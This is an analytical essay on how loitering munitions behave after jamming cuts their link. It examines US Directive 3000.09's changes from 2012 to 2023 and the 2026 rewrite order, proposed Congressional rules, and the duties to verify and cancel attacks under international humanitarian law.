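Suppose a commander launches a weapon that flies at 30 metres per second, and an enemy jams its link on the way. In the first version, the weapon has two targets. The first target is a radar beside a busy road, and the commander wants an operator to check the road before the attack. If the link fails, nobody can check, so the weapon goes instead to an isolated ammunition depot 6 kilometres away. In the second version, the weapon may attack any military truck in a 5-by-5-kilometre area if it loses its link. In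 both versions, assume the explosion endangers anyone within 50 metres.

| | Two-item list | Area of 5 km by 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| What the commander approved | One radar and one depot | A boundary and the description "military truck" |
| Possible attacks | Two | One for each object that the software might take for a military truck |
| Ground in danger | About 0.016 square kilometres | About 25 square kilometres |
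| What the commander knew about bystanders | What recent pictures of two places showed | The general pattern of life in the area |
| Extra flight after the link fails | About 200 seconds from the radar to the depot | About 28 minutes to search the area once |

The search area puts some 1,600 times as much ground in danger as the two sites, and no staff could study all of it as closely. The last row is based on a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide, so a full search takes ten passes of 5 kilometres each. A truck driving at 10 metres per second could cross the area three times during the search, so even a perfect count of vehicles at launch would soon be wrong.

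The count also affects how often the software attacks the wrong thing. Let *M* be the number of military trucks in the area and *C* the number of civilian vehicles. The software correctly recognises a share *d* of the military trucks and mistakes a share *f* of the civilian vehicles for them. If the weapon meets vehicles in random order and attacks the first match, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is roughly

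*fC / (fC + dM)*

With 20 military trucks, 400 civilian vehicles, *d* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the software would make 18 correct matches and 4 false ones if it scanned every vehicle. The chance that the weapon attacks a civilian vehicle is then about 18%. If all but two of the military trucks drive away before the weapon arrives, that chance rises to about 69%, although *d* and *f* are unchanged. The commander could therefore badly misjudge the risk even after reading in a test report that the false-match rate was 1%.

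A list avoids this problem but has its own weaknesses. Civilians may have taken shelter at the depot since it was last photographed, and the weapon would not detect them. An enemy who works out the rule can also protect the radar by switching on a jammer, which would send the weapon to the depot instead.

### Limits on time, area and type of target

The limits on time, area and target type that Bode and Watts recommend can all still apply after the link is lost, but they protect against different errors.

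A time limit restricts how much the situation can change. If the weapon in the example is allowed to search for only five minutes, it covers less than a fifth of the area, and a truck has time to drive 3 kilometres instead of 17. The weapon needs only a clock to apply the limit, so an enemy cannot defeat it by falsifying the weapon's position. The limit gives little protection against quick changes, such as a driver stopping beside a military truck to help ten seconds before impact.

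An area limit lets planners leave out places where they know civilians gather. But if spoofing shifts the 5-kilometre area sideways by 2 kilometres, 40% of the ground the weapon searches lies outside the approved boundary. If the false position drifted by 5 metres per second, the search would leave the approved area entirely in less than 17 minutes. Even when navigation is accurate, people can move into the area after launch. For example, families leaving a village may fill a road that was empty when the commander drew the boundary.

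A limit on target type works best for objects that have no civilian lookalikes. In the example, if the description were a military radar signal and the software falsely matched only one in 10,000 civilian objects, the chance of a wrong attack with two real targets left would fall from 69% to about 2%. But type is not all that matters about an object. A tank still fits the description when its crew is climbing out to surrender or when another weapon has already destroyed it.

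Combining the limits helps because a shorter search of a smaller area gives the software fewer chances to be wrong. But if planners make a limit too tight, the target often escapes, which gives commanders a reason to loosen the limit for the next mission.

Much depends on what the weapon does when it reaches a limit without finding a target. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* that a drone may continue "a bounded task" after losing its link, but he wants disconnection to have "explicit limits". He treats operating without a connection as an engineering question and leaves the separate question of operating without human authority to policy, law and ethics. These principles are sensible, but Scaleout sells the software, and its account of the Karlskoga trial omits the limits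 that people set there.

The same software allows a more cautious fallback. Scaleout writes that the drone can search without starting an approach, and that it stores what it finds until a radio link returns. A commander could therefore let a jammed drone keep searching but not attack, though this would mean losing targets that move before anyone sees the results.

The Raptor, a drone that Sweden is buying from the Danish company Nordic Wing, has a stricter rule. The company told Nordic Defence Sector that a person always confirms the target. The drone destroys itself in the air if it cannot find that target, runs low on power, suffers a critical failure or loses its radio uplink "for a prolonged period". A failed search therefore ends without an attack, though debris still falls on whatever is below. A weapon that instead moves on to the next-ranked object or widens its search may attack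 after each failure, in circumstances that the commander knew less about at launch. The Raptor's rule still depends on how long "prolonged" is, since a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in every minute without contact.

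## The US rule on weapons that lose communications

The maker of the Raptor chose to have its drone destroy itself after a long loss of contact. For about ten years, a Pentagon rule limited what a whole class of American weapons could attack "in the event of degraded or lost communications". The rule was a sentence in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. In January 2023 the department replaced the directive with a version that lacks this sentence. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite.

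The directive is internal policy, not law. It binds the US armed forces and the rest of the department, but not the CIA, as Human Rights Watch points out in its review of the 2023 version. It applies to the Switchblades the US Army buys, but not to the weapons Ukraine, Russia or Israel use.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can select targets itself counts as autonomous, even if an operator can watch and override it. The department calls autonomous weapons with this kind of oversight "operator-supervised".

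### The sentence of 2012

The 2012 sentence required semi-autonomous weapons carried on or built into uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. This still allowed most of the fallbacks that complete an attack. A weapon could fly on to a fixed target, stay locked on a vehicle or go to a secondary target, because a person had already chosen them, but it could not start looking for a target of opportunity.

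The rule may have covered loitering munitions, but neither version of the directive mentions them by name. The department defined an unmanned platform as one without an operator on board, which describes a Switchblade in flight. But the rule referred to weapons "onboard or integrated with" such platforms, and the same paragraph listed munitions separately from platforms. That wording fits a missile under a large drone better than a small aircraft that is itself the weapon. Reading the rule to include loitering munitions still makes more sense, since a loitering munition that has lost contact with its operator poses the same danger as a drone that has.

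The Department of Defense amended the directive in 2017, but only to update titles and references, so the sentence remained in force until 25 January 2023.

### The 2023 text and the missing explanation

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), semi-autonomous weapons avoid an extra review by senior officials only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The document mentions failing communications only in its glossary, as one possible cause of failure.

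The department gave general reasons for the update. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article (Garamone, 2023), cites advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment, and says the core of the directive is unchanged. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years (Breaking Defense, 2023).

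None of this explains why the sentence was dropped. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, goes through the new text paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* but does not mention the deletion. He says he comments only on the most significant changes. Human Rights Watch, which looked for weakened safeguards and questioned an official about several deleted words, does not mention it either.

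The department may have considered the sentence redundant. A weapon designed to pick new targets when jammed is not semi-autonomous under either version, so a rule forbidding semi-autonomous weapons from doing so largely repeats the definition. Or officials may have wanted more room for weapons that keep working under jamming. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. He gives this as a reason for updating the directive as a whole, not for removing the sentence. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, also thinks the update was meant to ease the adoption of such weapons. Redundancy is the simpler explanation, but the published record does not establish why the department removed the sentence.

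However, the 2012 sentence was not completely redundant, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend the weapon to do, while the sentence was about how they designed it. Suppose a weapon is meant to hold a locked target, but its software switches to another vehicle when the link and the lock fail together. Nobody intended this, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous by definition. The 2012 sentence would have forbidden this design. The 2023 text covers the same fault under general requirements for testing and robustness.

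### Whether a ban turned into an approval process

In 2012, the Pentagon wrote that designers "must" prevent a certain behaviour. Since 2023, a designer who wants a jammed weapon to search for targets has had to classify it as autonomous and ask for permission. This wording gives some support to the reading that the Pentagon banned a design in 2012 and in 2023 replaced the ban with a requirement for classification and senior approval.

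But the 2012 text also allowed autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for uses outside its listed policies if senior officials approved them before formal development and again before fielding. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the update, likewise stresses that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons that followed the rule on lost communications went through the normal approval process, but a weapon meant to choose new targets when jammed would have needed the senior officials' approval. Both versions required high-level approval for such a weapon, so the 2012 sentence is better described as a condition for avoiding that review than as a ban.

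In practice, the 2012 directive may have worked more like a ban than its text suggests. Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cites a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. When asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Because no weapon is known to have entered the review, designers have little reason to think they could get approval.

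The senior review has two stages. The Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target and that testers have tried the weapon against realistic enemy action. Jamming is an obvious example, so they ought to ask what the weapon does without its link, but the 2023 text does not specify what behavior is acceptable.

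### What a jammed weapon must still do

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never defined the appropriate level. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the appropriate level varies with circumstances. Horowitz reads the phrase as requiring an informed human decision before the use of force. That decision may come before launch, so on his reading a jammed weapon can meet the requirement even if no one can stop it.

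A more specific rule requires the weapon to complete an attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version included only the time limit, so the current text is stricter. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and place.

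When the link is down, the weapon cannot get further input, so it has to stop when it reaches its limits. But losing the link does not in itself trigger this rule. Suppose a commander allows a weapon 20 minutes in a certain area and an enemy jams it after four minutes. If it can still attack within that area and time, the rule lets it continue for the remaining 16 minutes. The rule would stop it sooner only if the commander had made a working link one of the limits. The text allows this because it also includes "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

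The department also applies its principles for artificial intelligence to these weapons. One principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An operator cannot do that when the link is jammed. Onboard software could, but only if it detects that something has gone wrong, which is hardest when it has mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one.

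Some of the rule's wording became softer in 2023. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved as expected, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider the new wording weaker. It is also more realistic, because no test programme can reproduce every kind of jamming a weapon may face.

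### How specific a target group has to be

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which the department used in 2012 but did not define until 2023. It now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class or type, such as a model of tank. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the new text.

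Under this definition, a weapon sent to attack any military truck in a 5-by-5-kilometre area is autonomous, because it has only a type of target. The three types of vehicle on Scaleout's list for the Swedish drone would not count as a specific target group either. A particular row of bombers that planners had picked out on an airfield would probably count as one, even if software chose which bomber to hit.

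The rule is harder to apply to moving targets. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the rule allows the drones to hunt them one by one. At 10 metres per second, a tank can travel 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so each could in theory be anywhere in an area of about 450 square kilometres. The software would have no obvious way to distinguish the original tanks from others of the same model, so it would be searching for a type of tank, although the commander had approved an attack on a particular group. An operator with a working link could select the tanks again. If jamming had cut the link, a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch would in effect have become autonomous on the way.

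Homing munitions that find their target after launch raise a similar problem. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the sensor switches on. This becomes less likely the longer a loitering munition waits, because other vehicles can drive into view.

### Exemptions, the waiver and the meaning of failure

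The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and manually guided munitions, such as those steered by wire. This exclusion would probably apply to a drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable until impact.

The rule also covers some weapons that do not need the senior review. These are semi-autonomous weapons, weapons that apply non-lethal force to equipment without physical impact, such as jammers, and operator-supervised weapons used for certain defensive tasks. The defensive weapons may select equipment, such as incoming missiles, as targets, but not people. In 2023 the department extended their exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so the operator no longer has to be near the weapon. People on the spot could have shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand, as Scharre notes, but a distant supervisor needs a communications link to do so.

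The glossary suggests that supervision ought to survive jamming. An operator-supervised weapon must let people stop an attack even after a "weapon system failure", and the department includes jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read literally, the definition excludes a weapon that operators can stop only over a radio link an enemy can jam. A loitering munition sent to attack enemy vehicles could not use the defensive exemption even if it met the definition, but one used to intercept drones over a base might qualify.

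A sentence added in 2023 limits what designers have to do about failures. They must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean "never engaging targets". Aborting whenever a weapon loses contact would often be safest for bystanders, but the department does not require it. The standard is about whether the weapon hits something the commander did not intend, not whether anyone could have called it off. Human Rights Watch objects that never attacking may be the right answer for a weapon without meaningful human control.

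The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 rule, the officials responsible for the review had to request the waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Scharre points out that since 2023 any one of them has been able to request it. The exception for the legal review is also gone, but another paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the department buys or modifies. The waiver does not affect the rules on human judgement, time and area. Heavy jamming that defeats a weapon already in use is the kind of urgent need for which a commander might seek a waiver.

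### How the fallbacks are classified

The department has not published a classification of the fallbacks that a loitering munition may use when it loses its link. The table applies the 2023 definitions to them.

| Fallback | Category under the 2023 text | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the link to return | Semi-autonomous, if an operator must still select the target | No |
| Go back | Does not affect the category, since there is no attack | No |
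| Self-destruct or crash harmlessly | Does not affect the category, since there is no attack | No |
| Follow the planned route to a fixed target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Stay on a locked target | Semi-autonomous, as guidance onto a selected target | No |
| Go to a secondary target | Semi-autonomous, if an operator selected that target or a specific group | No |
| Search for a target of opportunity | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

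A weapon with several fallbacks belongs in the strictest category that applies to any of them. If its makers add a search mode for use under jamming, the whole weapon needs the senior review, even if crews rarely use that mode. Scharre considers this an important clarification.

The rule is weaker where a weapon has an ability that nobody officially intends to use. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly complete an attack by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision. If the armed forces buy such a drone only for use with an operator's approval, they can classify it as semi-autonomous. Commanders then need specific approval to use or modify it to select targets. Under jamming, human control may then depend on whether the crew follows the rules.

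Just Security also reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. If so, that fallback is semi-autonomous, and the 2012 sentence would have permitted it too.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available, and it is not known what an update would require of weapons that lose communications. Some of the rules may stay secret, since the memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

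The memorandum contains no rule on lost communications, and its general aims conflict when a weapon is jammed. AI systems must be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. They must also be "robust", meaning able to keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside their intended conditions. A weapon that carries on after losing contact can't be monitored or corrected from outside, but one that breaks off stops performing. The White House also wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". If officials see the senior review as such a barrier, this aim favours weapons that carry on.

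Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week later to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also suggested that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident and make the host country restrict American bases or flights.

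Gallego's question about enemy manipulation comes closest to asking about lost links, because jamming and spoofing are two of the easiest ways to attempt manipulation from a distance. An enemy could gain far more by jamming a weapon that then searches for targets near an allied village than by jamming one that then crashes in an empty field.

Directive 3000.09 requires a person to be responsible for using a weapon, but that person does not have to be able to intervene once it is flying. This does not support a Pentagon official's claim, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Horowitz had explained a year earlier that the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive and that his office left it out on purpose.

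### The proposals in Congress

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that includes its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of them to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft would make the existing review process and the requirement for appropriate human judgement law. It would also require weapons to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

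How much this would change for a jammed weapon depends on whether the means of intervention must work throughout the flight. If so, a weapon that lost its link would have to break off then, or at least before choosing a target. If the weapon only has to include such means, an abort command would be enough, even if jamming could block it.

The committee also wants the Pentagon to keep records of how weapons select targets and to set up a repository of failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators answer the question they could not answer about the Kargu-2 in Libya. But a loitering munition's explosion often destroys its records, so the most useful ones would come from weapons that aborted or from tests under jamming. According to Liang, the testing office that would judge whether weapons behave as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

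The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would extend the directive to mission planning, which could matter for secondary targets. A weapon that flies to a listed depot after losing its link is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the depot. If software drew up the list and a hurried officer approved it, the weapon would still be classed as semi-autonomous, but much less human judgement would have gone into selecting the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the targeting software as part of the weapon system. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress.

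### Arguments for and against changing the directive

The main military argument for more autonomy is that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where no link works. He considers that people have exercised judgement because a commander authorised the attack and an operator launched the missile, even though nobody can overrule the missile afterwards. He compares the weapon to existing radar-guided missiles.

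The comparison is convincing for a missile that flies briefly through airspace where almost everything is military, but less so for a loitering munition that searches roads and villages for half an hour. Horowitz accepts much of this. He writes that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is, and he expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight.

His argument also gives little support for loosening the rules. He thinks that myths about the directive have held back autonomous weapons more than its requirements have, and that the Pentagon should explain the policy better. If the directive prohibits nothing and asks only for checks that any good weapon should pass, rewriting it could save little except the time the reviews take. That time may matter in a war where jamming methods change within weeks, but the waiver already exists for urgent cases.

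Just Security opposes a complete overhaul of the US rule and recommends clearer definitions, especially of how tightly planners must define a specific target group. Human Rights Watch wants the United States to prohibit weapons that select targets without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The rule's wording matters more because the administration wants to spend far more on autonomous weapons. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* reports that it has requested $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group, up from $225 million.

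The Pentagon could restore the 2012 sentence and state that it applies to loitering munitions. This would add few restrictions, because a weapon meant to search for new targets after losing its link already needs senior approval, which the armed forces could still seek. Weapons could still finish attacks on targets an operator had already chosen. Testers already have to try weapons against realistic countermeasures, and under the restored sentence they could check that a weapon whose link is cut attacks only targets an operator had selected.

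## International law on attacks that can no longer be called off

Directive 3000.09 governs only the US Department of Defense. The law of armed conflict applies to every state at war, but no treaty has a rule specifically for a weapon that has lost its link. Lawyers have to apply general duties instead, most of them in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but its core duties on precautions are also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too.

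### The duties to verify and to cancel

Under Article 57, people who "plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. Under the proportionality rule, they also must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

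Once an attack is under way, it "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must act, but lawyers generally read it as covering the people who carry out the attack, such as an operator watching the video.

To cancel an attack, an operator has to know that something is wrong and be able to stop the weapon. A 2005 Red Cross study of customary law describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel, but an operator who still has video and cannot send commands has no feasible way to do so. If jamming blocks the video but not the commands, the operator can stop the weapon but cannot see whether anything is wrong. Losing the video does not by itself trigger the duty to cancel. But Article 57 also requires "constant care"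 to spare civilians, so an operator who had not finished checking the target would have good reason to abort.

An operator is therefore unlikely to break the law merely by failing to stop a jammed weapon. The harder legal questions concern the people who chose the weapon, its fallback and the moment of launch, because those choices determine what is feasible later. Suppose a commander expects heavy jamming around a market and sends a radio-controlled drone, although an adequate drone controlled by fibre-optic cable was available. The commander has needlessly given up the chance to cancel the attack, and the duty to choose suitable weapons and tactics covers that decision.

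### The comparison with an artillery shell

Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but lawyers do not read Article 57 as a ban on artillery. The people who plan the attack verify the target and weigh the likely civilian harm before the gun fires. If a child then walks up to the target, whether the planners broke the law depends on what they knew or should have found out. On this view, a loitering munition that loses its link is legally the same as a shell that takes longer to arrive.

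Devitt (2021) makes the moral version of this argument in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She writes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired acted on the best knowledge they had. She compares a loitering munition that keeps to a target a person selected to an arrow with stabilisers that hold it on the archer's chosen path. The arrow still does what the archer intended, even though nobody controls it in flight.

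Devitt also gives two reasons to doubt the comparison. Control weakens as the time between the decision and its result grows. And a weapon with sensors might detect the child and turn away, which a shell cannot do. She imagines a drone that normally confirms targets with its own recognition software, a human operator and outside intelligence. If an enemy cuts its communications, only the software is left, and Devitt thinks the drone may have to withdraw because there is no longer enough justification for an attack.

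The legal objection is that a weapon sent to search has no target to verify at launch. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was judged. The table applies these tasks to a weapon that loses its link after an operator has locked it onto a truck, and to one that starts searching for trucks when its link fails.

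| Task | Locked onto a truck before the link failed | Searching for trucks after the link failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Operator, through the camera | The weapon's camera |
| Judge its reliability | Operator | Software, using a threshold that people set |
| Decide whether the target is lawful | Operator, for this truck | People before launch, for a type of truck |
| Confirm that this is the right object | Operator | Software |

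In the right-hand column, people have made a legal judgement only about a category. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument, Sari argues that the status of mobile rocket launchers as military objectives does not show that a sensor has found a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. He also argues that Danish, Norwegian and American military manuals tie verification to the particular person or object.

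Even with the Harpy, software performs the last task. Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. Before the strike, its recognition software learns what a type of target looks like. The software then identifies targets by appearance, which is only a proxy for what makes an object a lawful target. The bomb's users also set the policy on whether it may attack secondary targets.

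Sari thinks the law allows people to delegate parts of verification to a machine, provided they can predict how it will perform and account for it afterwards. He does not conclude that a person has to watch throughout. He sees three ways to handle the judgements that remain after launch. The weapon can hand control back to a person, make the judgements itself, or break off whenever an attack would require a judgement it cannot make.

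Jamming prevents a weapon from handing the decision to a human operator. Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so a jammed weapon that is searching for a target can in practice only break off the attack. It would have to do so whenever the attack was expected to damage anything civilian, even a parked car, because any such damage calls for a proportionality judgement. Under that rule, a weapon searching for radars in a desert could still attack fairly often, but one searching for trucks on village roads rarely could.

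### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful. According to Sari's account for the Lieber Institute, the ICRC treats the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, and requires the user to be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation.

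Like the shell argument, this places the decisive judgement before launch, but few long searches could meet its condition. The ICRC proposes strict limits on target types, duration and area to make such a judgement realistic. In a working paper for the UN talks, ICRC (2026) also recommends a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and restricts the rest to objects that are military by nature. A Harpy hunting military radars could comply with that restriction, but the Russian drone sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could not, because a petrol station is not military by nature.

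Sari objects that an attacker cannot verify a target at activation if the weapon has not yet found one. He adds that the ICRC itself wants the attacker to keep gathering information during an attack, as far as feasible, and does not accept instructions issued in advance as sufficient precautions. If a weapon selects its own targets, the machine has to do this checking after launch. He also argues that if people had to make every legal judgement before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not go that far, since it would ban only unpredictable weapons and those that target people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes the compatible argument that the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets limits when and where forces may use autonomous weapons but does not support a blanket ban.

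The two readings can lead to different decisions about, for example, an attack near a road that fleeing families might use. On the ICRC's reading, a commander who cannot rule out an unlawful strike there must not launch. On Sari's, the commander may launch if the weapon will reliably abort the attack when civilians are near. Sari is right that nobody can verify an object before it has been found. But his approach depends on evidence of how the software performs, which manufacturers have mostly not published, while a commander can apply the ICRC's test using only a map, a clock and a list of permitted targets.

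### A link lost eight seconds or one hour before impact

Suppose an operator has locked a weapon onto a military truck and loses the link eight seconds before impact. A person has already completed all four of Sari's tasks for this truck. The operator's information is also more recent than a gun crew's, since a howitzer shell fired at long range can be in the air for a minute. The comparison with a shell is therefore sound in this case. Requiring unbroken supervision would add little protection and would let any small jammer defeat the attack.

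One exception is a strike that the commander approved on condition that the operator check a nearby doorway on the way in. If the link fails before the operator has done so, the precautions are incomplete and the weapon should break off, even though it has only eight seconds left to fly.

If the link fails an hour before impact, the legality of the attack depends on what the munition is programmed to do without it. Cruise missiles can fly for an hour or more to a fixed target, and lawyers do not consider an attack unlawful just because the flight is long. Such an attack is easiest to justify legally where civilians are unlikely to come near the target, as with the parked bombers in Operation Spiderweb.

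The comparison with a shell fails if the weapon spends the hour searching. A gun crew fires at a place that someone has chosen for a reason. A weapon flying at 30 metres per second with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide can search 54 square kilometres in an hour, an area almost as large as Manhattan. Under the ICRC's test, the commander would have to be satisfied at launch that the weapon could not make an unlawful strike anywhere in that area during the hour.

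An hour also leaves much more time for a reason to cancel the attack to become apparent. A second drone may film refugees entering the area, the enemy unit may surrender, or a ceasefire may begin. Hardly anyone could learn of this and act on it within eight seconds, but within an hour a headquarters could easily learn that it had a duty to cancel and have no way of doing so. Planners can foresee this, so a search that may outlast the link needs a short time limit or an automatic abort.

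Those who want continuing supervision are therefore right about long searches, but not about the last seconds of a locked attack. The most important factor is whether a person had identified the individual target before the link failed. The length of the flight matters mainly because the surroundings, and sometimes the target's status, can change.

### Mines and torpedoes that nobody controls

States have made rules about uncontrolled weapons before. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines drifted into shipping lanes and sank neutral vessels, some after the war ended. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The convention also forbids torpedoes that "do not become harmless when they have missed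 their mark".

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed in 1996, adds limits on failure rates. It covers mines on land, including remotely delivered mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. "No more than 10%" of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inert, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first only just meets its limit, the backup may fail in at most 1% of cases. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rate for them.

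Hague Convention VIII and Amended Protocol II do not directly regulate loitering munitions. The Hague convention covers naval contact mines and torpedoes. The protocol defines a mine as a munition "placed under, on or near the ground or other surface area" and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it. A weapon circling overhead does not fit that definition. A drone that lands beside a road might fit it if an approaching vehicle sets off the warhead without an operator's command.

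There is still some basis for comparing the weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon also covers landmines and anti-radiation missiles, although they think this makes it too broad to be very useful. But a contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, while a loitering munition checks for a particular signal or shape. The case for making the munition harmless is therefore weaker when it targets military radars than when it targets vehicles that look like civilian ones.

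The time limits set for mines do not suit loitering munitions. In a current of one metre per second, a drifting mine travels 3.6 kilometres in an hour. A loitering munition flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in two minutes and could be up to 108 kilometres away after an hour. The 30-day limit in Amended Protocol II would have no effect on a weapon that can stay in the air for nine hours at most. A 10% failure rate for self-destruction would also be too high over a town. If 1,000 jammed weapons were set to self-destruct, 100 could fail to do so, and a backup that worked days later could not stop them from hitting something within minutes. A backup would still help with duds, because a warhead that becomes inert when the battery runs out is less dangerous to whoever finds the wreck.

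The 1907 convention's distinction between torpedoes and drifting mines applies to loitering munitions much better than its numbers do. A torpedo may run on towards the ship its crew aimed at, although nobody can recall it, and has to become harmless only if it misses. Because a drifting mine has no chosen target, it must become harmless soon after control ends. Under a similar rule, a loitering munition could finish an attack on a target that a person had locked, but would have to end its flight safely if it missed, lost the lock or had no target when the link failed. Courts are unlikely to read this into a treaty about the sea, but it is a sensible model for a new rule.

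If anchored mines "cease to be under surveillance", the convention also requires the state that laid them to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. A similar rule could require Ukraine or Russia to warn a neighbour when a drone goes astray. But a drone that flies to stored coordinates without sending any signal gives its launchers no sign that it is lost.

### The UN text on autonomous weapons

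The UN talks take place under the same convention as Amended Protocol II. The convention's member states agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report creates no new legal duties, but it contains "elements of an instrument" that states could later turn into a treaty or a political declaration.

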